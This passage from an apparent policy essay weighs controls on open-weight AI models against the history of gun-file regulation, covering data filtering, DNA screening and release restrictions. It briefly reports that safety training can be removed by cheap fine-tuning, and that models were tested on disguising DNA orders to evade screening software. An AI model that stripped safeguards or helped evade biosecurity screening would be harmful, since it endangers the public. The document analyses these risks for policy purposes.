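| UK AI Security Institute, for most of 2025 | Cyber ability | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI compares the general gap in 2026 to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI, the UK institute in the table, based its 2026 estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, it found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. Epoch AI's later estimate is for GLM-5.3 and uses a different index, so the two estimates don't show that the gap has widened again.

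*How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. On that basis, Epoch AI's four-month estimate could be nearly eight months. But the private figures may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse.

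At the current pace, a lead of a few months matters. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models could do reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long.

As costs fall, more people gain access to the same abilities. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the performance of the best models from a year earlier or less. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months* reports that the open-weight models AISI tested were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched.

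A restriction that lasts six months can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to prepare. Software companies could use a closed model to find and fix flaws before an open-weight model can find them. Without such preparation, the restriction mostly postpones the harm.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can try to make a model less useful to attackers by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Unlike a refusal, this aims to keep the model from learning the material. An attacker who wants the model to use the missing knowledge has to find suitable data and train the model on it, or supply the information in each request.

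*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which researchers greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. One method of filtering training data used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. The protection seems to last best when developers filter out material from a whole scientific field. Filtering works poorly for very narrow topics and for general behaviour such as refusing harmful requests.

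OpenAI had less encouraging results from filtering. When it trained gpt-oss, it filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. With refusals trained out, the two models did about equally well on biology tests.

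This is weak evidence against thorough filtering, because a model can learn a great deal from the half that remains. It does show that a developer can't assume its filter worked just because it removed a lot of data. The developer has to test the finished model for the knowledge the filter was meant to remove, and test it again after someone has tried to put that knowledge back.

Not every developer filters training data for specific dangers. Reflection AI removed sexual material and sensitive personal data from Beam's training data, and it plans to add filters for individual harms when it trains future models. Beam scored high on the pathogen test, as one would expect of a model trained on ordinary biology.

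Filtering is harder for cyber risks. A programmer who fixes security flaws needs to understand how attackers exploit them, so a model without that knowledge would also be worse at defence. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones. In biology, filtering mainly disadvantages researchers in the filtered field, who could instead use a closed model with checks on who has access.

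### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone with perfect instructions for making a virus still needs its genetic material. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These suppliers can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Screening works the same way whether the customer learned what to order from an open-weight model, a closed one or a textbook.

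AI may also help people get past the screening. Reflection AI tested whether models could disguise orders for ten sequences of concern so that screening software wouldn't recognize them. Kimi K3 had the highest average score of the 13 models, at 46.2%, and Beam scored 27.9%. Nobody placed a real order, and a commercial supplier might have caught disguises that the test software missed. The scores are still a reason to update screening software regularly and to check customers as well as sequences.

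The law on screening was still unsettled going into 2026. Under a 2024 US federal framework, federally funded scientists were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace that framework. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to require suppliers to screen. The European Commission had proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law.

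A condition on research grants does little to stop a would-be attacker, who is unlikely to have a grant. A law that applied to every supplier would also cover privately funded buyers, but they could still look for a supplier in a country without such a law, or for a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory. A thorough law would also have to cover the sellers of those machines.

Cyberattacks offer no similar place to check an order. The nearest equivalents are the cloud companies that rent out servers for large models and the target's own defences. A cloud company may be unable to tell an attacker from a security tester, since both ask a model to look for flaws. Faster software updates protect users without anyone having to identify the attacker.

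### Which number each control changes

The table uses the invented case of the catastrophic attack to show how the controls differ. In that case, the model adds 20,000 expected deaths a year if there are no controls. Each row shows the result of applying one control by itself, with a degree of success that is also invented.

| Control | Number it changes | Expected deaths the model adds in the first year |
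|---|---|---|
| Holding back the weights, until an equal open-weight model appears after six months | Change in success rate, for half the year | 10,000 |
| Data filtering that removes half the uplift | Change in success rate: 0.01% to 0.02% | 10,000 |
| DNA screening that stops nine in ten attacks that would have succeeded | Success rate with and without the model: 0.001% to 0.003% | 2,000 |
| Policing that deters half of those who would try | Attempts: 50 people | 10,000 |
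| Vaccines and early detection that halve the deaths | Harm per success: 500,000 deaths | 10,000 |

The last three also reduce harm unrelated to the model. In the example, expected deaths were 10,000 a year before the release and would be 3,000 a year with the model released and DNA screening in place. Screening would therefore more than make up for the release, but only if it stopped nine in ten attacks that would otherwise succeed, including those by people who use the model to evade screening.

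Controls on the model achieve much less against the common attack. Nine in ten attackers already succeed without the model, so it raises expected deaths only from 900 to 920 a year. Keeping the model from every attacker would prevent 20 deaths a year, while halving the number of attempts would prevent 460.

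## Which gun results carry over to model weights

A result from the gun cases is useful for AI policy only if the facts behind it also hold for model weights. Takedowns of the Liberator's files failed because copying a file costs almost nothing, and so does copying weights. Rules on gun kits worked better because kit sellers need stock and a steady flow of customers, while someone who publishes a model needs neither.

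| Feature | Gun file | Open-weight model | Effect on control of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the original | A hobbyist's time and some test prints | Often millions of dollars in computing | Makes it easier |
| First publishers | Anyone who can design parts | A small number of companies, many of them Chinese | Easier at home, hard abroad |
| Size and hardware | Small enough to email; a $200 to $300 printer | From about 14 gigabytes and a gaming PC to well over a terabyte and a rented server | Easier for the largest models only |
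| Improvement after release | Anyone can redesign the gun | Anyone can fine-tune the model; few can build a better one | Makes it easier |
| Legitimate uses | Few besides making or studying guns | Software, office work, research and much else | Makes it more costly |
| Same result elsewhere | Factory guns, stolen guns, other files | Often another free model of similar ability | Harder once a rival is out |
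| Physical step | Always | For a biological attack, yes; for a cyberattack, hardly any | Depends on the harm |
| Worst single misuse | A mass shooting | Possibly a pandemic | Strengthens the case for acting early |

### Published copies stay available

In 2018, a Seattle judge stopped Defense Distributed from posting its gun files. Two days later, Meyer (2018) reported in *Those Banned 3D-Printed Gun Files Are Now Available on Another Site* that another publisher had them. This result depends on people not bound by the order being able to copy the files easily, which is also true of model weights. Casper and colleagues put downloads of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month. Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, so fewer people will keep a spare copy of it than of a pistol file, but a few hundred copies would be enough to keep it available.

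Not all old copies stay as dangerous as they were, though. A Liberator printed today works as well as one printed in 2013. An old model also keeps its original abilities, but software companies will have fixed many of the flaws it can find. Vaccines and other biological defences take much longer to develop, so accurate advice about making a pathogen stays dangerous for longer.

In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security writer Muffett applies the same lesson to weights that a company wants to keep private, citing failed attempts to control the Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films. The comparison works better for published weights than for private ones, because a new song reaches thousands of buyers on its first day, while a closed model stays on servers run by its developer and perhaps a few cloud companies. Meta's LLaMA did leak within about a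 week, but Meta had already sent the weights to outside researchers.

### Few companies can make the original

Restricting one publisher of gun files achieved little because anyone with design skills could publish more. By contrast, very few organizations can train a leading AI model. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the training run for Mistral's Large 4 would have cost about $17 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. A rule that applies before release can therefore bind identifiable companies.

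Some American legislators want such a rule. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. One of the other two proposals is still a discussion draft.

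Having few producers helps much less when they are in another country. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 approached the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and an American licence requirement wouldn't have stopped the company from posting it from China. But a few companies in China are still easier to regulate than thousands of pseudonymous hobbyists. An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the AI developers that matter, while no treaty could cover everyone able to design a gun part. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

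Distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers, could enlarge the group of producers because it takes much less computing than starting from scratch. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot AI of building K3 partly this way. Distillation still requires a company with chips and engineers, so it lets more companies compete but doesn't turn hobbyists into producers.

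### Users can alter a model but rarely surpass it

Stopping one gun designer doesn't stop the designs from improving, because designers build on one another's work. The FGC-9 came from an earlier design, and Everytown describes an online community that test-prints new ones. GNET reported in 2024 that Defense Distributed's site charged members at least $60 a year, but its licence allowed anyone to modify and repost the files.

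Downloaded weights are harder to build on than downloaded gun files. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) argue in *Open-Access AI* that even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build something like Llama 3, because Meta did not release the training data. They compare the task to recovering a recipe from a finished cake. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar point. It notes that in 2016, critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open feared that anyone with a released model could become a leading laboratory, whereas today's users can run a model but not improve on it.

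If that is right, ending new releases would slow public models' progress far more than the State Department's 2013 letter slowed gun design. But "not improve" is too strong, because for an attacker, a model that no longer refuses is an improvement. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing Llama's safeguards at under $200, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models fine-tuned to remove safeguards are already available. A rule that applies before release can limit what public models are able to do, but it can't control what they refuse after people alter them.

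A developer that published its data and training code along with its weights would give others much more to build on. Legislators therefore have reason to treat these components separately. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) also separate them in a law-review article, which distinguishes computing power, data, source code and weights.

### A ban on weights would burden more lawful users

New Jersey's ban on sharing gun files affects a fairly small group, mainly designers, hobbyists and gun-rights activists. It can be strict without disrupting much else because a receiver file has one obvious use. General AI models have many uses, so an equally strict ban on sharing their weights would disrupt more. DoorDash alone has deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

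Restricting open-weight models would especially hurt countries that can't train their own. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Elsewhere, an organization that wants a model under its own control may have to download a small one and run it on ordinary servers. Stout argues that free models could also improve security by running locally and checking for phishing and suspicious activity on billions of devices whose owners will never pay $200 a month for a leading closed model.

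Some models have a narrow purpose, such as an add-on that reproduces one real woman's face and body, or a model fine-tuned and advertised for fraud. These resemble a receiver file much more than Kimi K3 does. A ban modelled on New Jersey's would fit them better, although copies would survive here too.

### Where a physical step follows

The most successful gun controls applied to things a user has to obtain, such as kits and ammunition. A biological attack also requires materials that the attacker has to obtain, but a cyberattack mostly doesn't, because malicious code has no physical parts to license or mark with serial numbers.

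Defense Distributed's lawyers rely on the physical step for a different purpose. Blackman and Flores write that gun files "do not self-execute" because someone still has to make the gun. A publisher of weights would find this harder to argue, since a model needs little more than a computer to produce answers. Before the Third Circuit ruled, Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights serve mainly as instructions to machines. Rozenshtein added that most people use AI through a company's service, so they could keep using it if the government restricted weights.

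Gomes argues for regulating chips because every use of a model requires a physical computer. Published weights, Gomes writes, "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption and failed because code is easy to copy. Export controls on physical equipment have worked reasonably well because officials can trace it. Gomes proposes that new AI chips keep signed records of large training runs, restrict the most capable models to approved machines, and lose some functions if they stop reporting to an authority.

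The comparison with encryption is accurate for weights that are already public, but less so for weights that haven't been released. A single professor could write an encryption algorithm, and others could reproduce it from a paper. Training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips running for weeks or months, so it is more like enriching uranium. Someone who accepts Gomes's premise about copying could therefore still favour strict rules on release.

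The chip proposal resembles the laws on 3D printers, since both depend on a machine that checks what its owner is doing. It has a better chance of working because people can build a printer from common parts and replace its software, whereas Gomes notes that Nvidia designs most leading AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. But existing chips will keep running for years without such controls. The training records would cover only large runs, so they would also miss the removal of safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. If the most capable models ran only on approved machines, users could no longer copy them freely, so the models would not be open in the usual sense.

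Gomes also acknowledges that governments could use controls on chips to watch lawful research or hurt a company's competitors. Critics of the printer laws have much the same worry about software that blocks gun printing.

Stout agrees that weights are much harder to control than physical equipment such as quantum computers, which need bulky refrigerators and shielding. But Stout doubts that export controls have lasting effects even on such equipment. In a study Stout cites, a 2007 American rule reduced Chinese imports of the controlled goods at first, but the affected companies then spent more on research and filed more patents. Stout would instead rely on companies that sell access to models, since they can see how customers behave. These companies could catch distillation and the misuse of closed models, but they can't see what people do with downloaded weights on a home computer.

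EFF also made the encryption comparison as a legal argument in June 2026, when it likened the export controls on Anthropic's models to the encryption rules it had fought in the 1990s. It argued that people need such software to communicate and exchange ideas. This argument doesn't depend on copying, so it also applies to closed models. But encryption mainly protects its user and at worst hides a crime, while a model may carry out much of a cyberattack. EFF accepts that the cyber risks of advanced AI might justify limited regulation.

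### Substitutes for a restricted model

Takedowns from Thingiverse probably deterred few determined gun makers because similar files were easy to find. Many open-weight models have equally close substitutes. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, other public models did about as well on a test of practical biology knowledge. Blocking that model alone would therefore have denied an attacker very little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement on judging openness by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already available.

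A model that is clearly ahead of every public rival has no free substitute until one catches up, so delaying its release could keep attackers from an ability they can't get anywhere else, at least for some months. No gun file has ever been in that position. Factory guns were always better than printed ones and always on sale, so delaying a file only kept people from one inferior way to get a gun.

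Gomes warns that restrictions will push people towards unsupervised tools and foreign suppliers. The evidence includes a 2025 survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. That shows how office workers respond to a company rule when the alternative is free and easy to get. Fewer people may switch when the alternative takes more effort, as California's figures on ghost guns suggest, but nearly everyone would switch from a blocked model to an equally good free one.

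### Arguments that compare AI with guns

Some defenders of open weights have adapted a gun-rights slogan. Astral Codex Ten gives their version as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Mark MacCarthy replies in Tech Policy Press that the original slogan didn't stop governments from banning guns, "to the great improvement of public safety". MacCarthy wants the United States to ban any model, open or closed, that fails a safety assessment. MacCarthy argues that criminals would still need a site such as Hugging Face or a cloud company such as Amazon to use a banned model, and that American law can reach both.

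MacCarthy's argument treats weights as if they were guns, but they are closer to gun files. A gun ban is enforceable because someone has to make or smuggle each weapon and keep it supplied with ammunition. People who have already downloaded a model don't need Hugging Face to keep using it, and if the model is small, they don't need to rent a server from Amazon either. The argument is much stronger for the largest models, which most people can run only on a rented server. As MacCarthy recognizes, it also depends on foreign governments, since a user could rent a server abroad.

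A ban would probably drive dangerous models onto the dark web and make them unattractive to ordinary companies, as MacCarthy expects, but those companies are unlikely to be the attackers. Amodei makes this objection to proposals to stop American businesses from using Chinese models.

*OSD 384*, an issue of the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, draws the opposite lesson from guns. It recommends thinking about AI through the Second Amendment, arguing that dangerous technology should be widely held and that its good uses will solve the problems its bad uses create. Nvidia, Microsoft and the other companies that signed the letter against broad restrictions make a milder argument, that open weights let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards (quoted in Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

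Both arguments assume that defenders gain at least as much as attackers. That is plausible for software, since a company can run the same model on its own code and fix what it finds. It is much less plausible for biology, because a person with a language model can't stop an epidemic the way an armed bystander can sometimes stop a gunman. Amodei worries that capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute.

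### How bad a single misuse could be

Governments could learn to regulate gun files by trial and error. A printed gun can kill several people, but waiting for seizure figures before tightening a rule doesn't risk millions of lives. Trial and error is safe only while the harm from the worst single misuse stays limited. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the harm would no longer be limited once a model had expert-level skill in virology, and calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. It recommends testing and independent evaluation before release for models that might have such abilities.

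An Astral Codex Ten post accepts much of the danger but favors waiting to seek a ban. Most bioterrorists are ineffective, with a median of zero deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list. The post argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that the first deaths will frighten governments into a ban. It argues that trying to win one before then would use up political support and probably fail.

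Waiting works only if a small attack comes before a large one and the ban that follows can still prevent the large one. The post concedes that there may be no small attack first, because attempts are so rare and AI is improving so fast. The gun cases are a reason to doubt that the ban would prevent the large attack. It could stop the next release, but the model used in the first attack would still be on people's computers, as the Liberator files were after May 2013.
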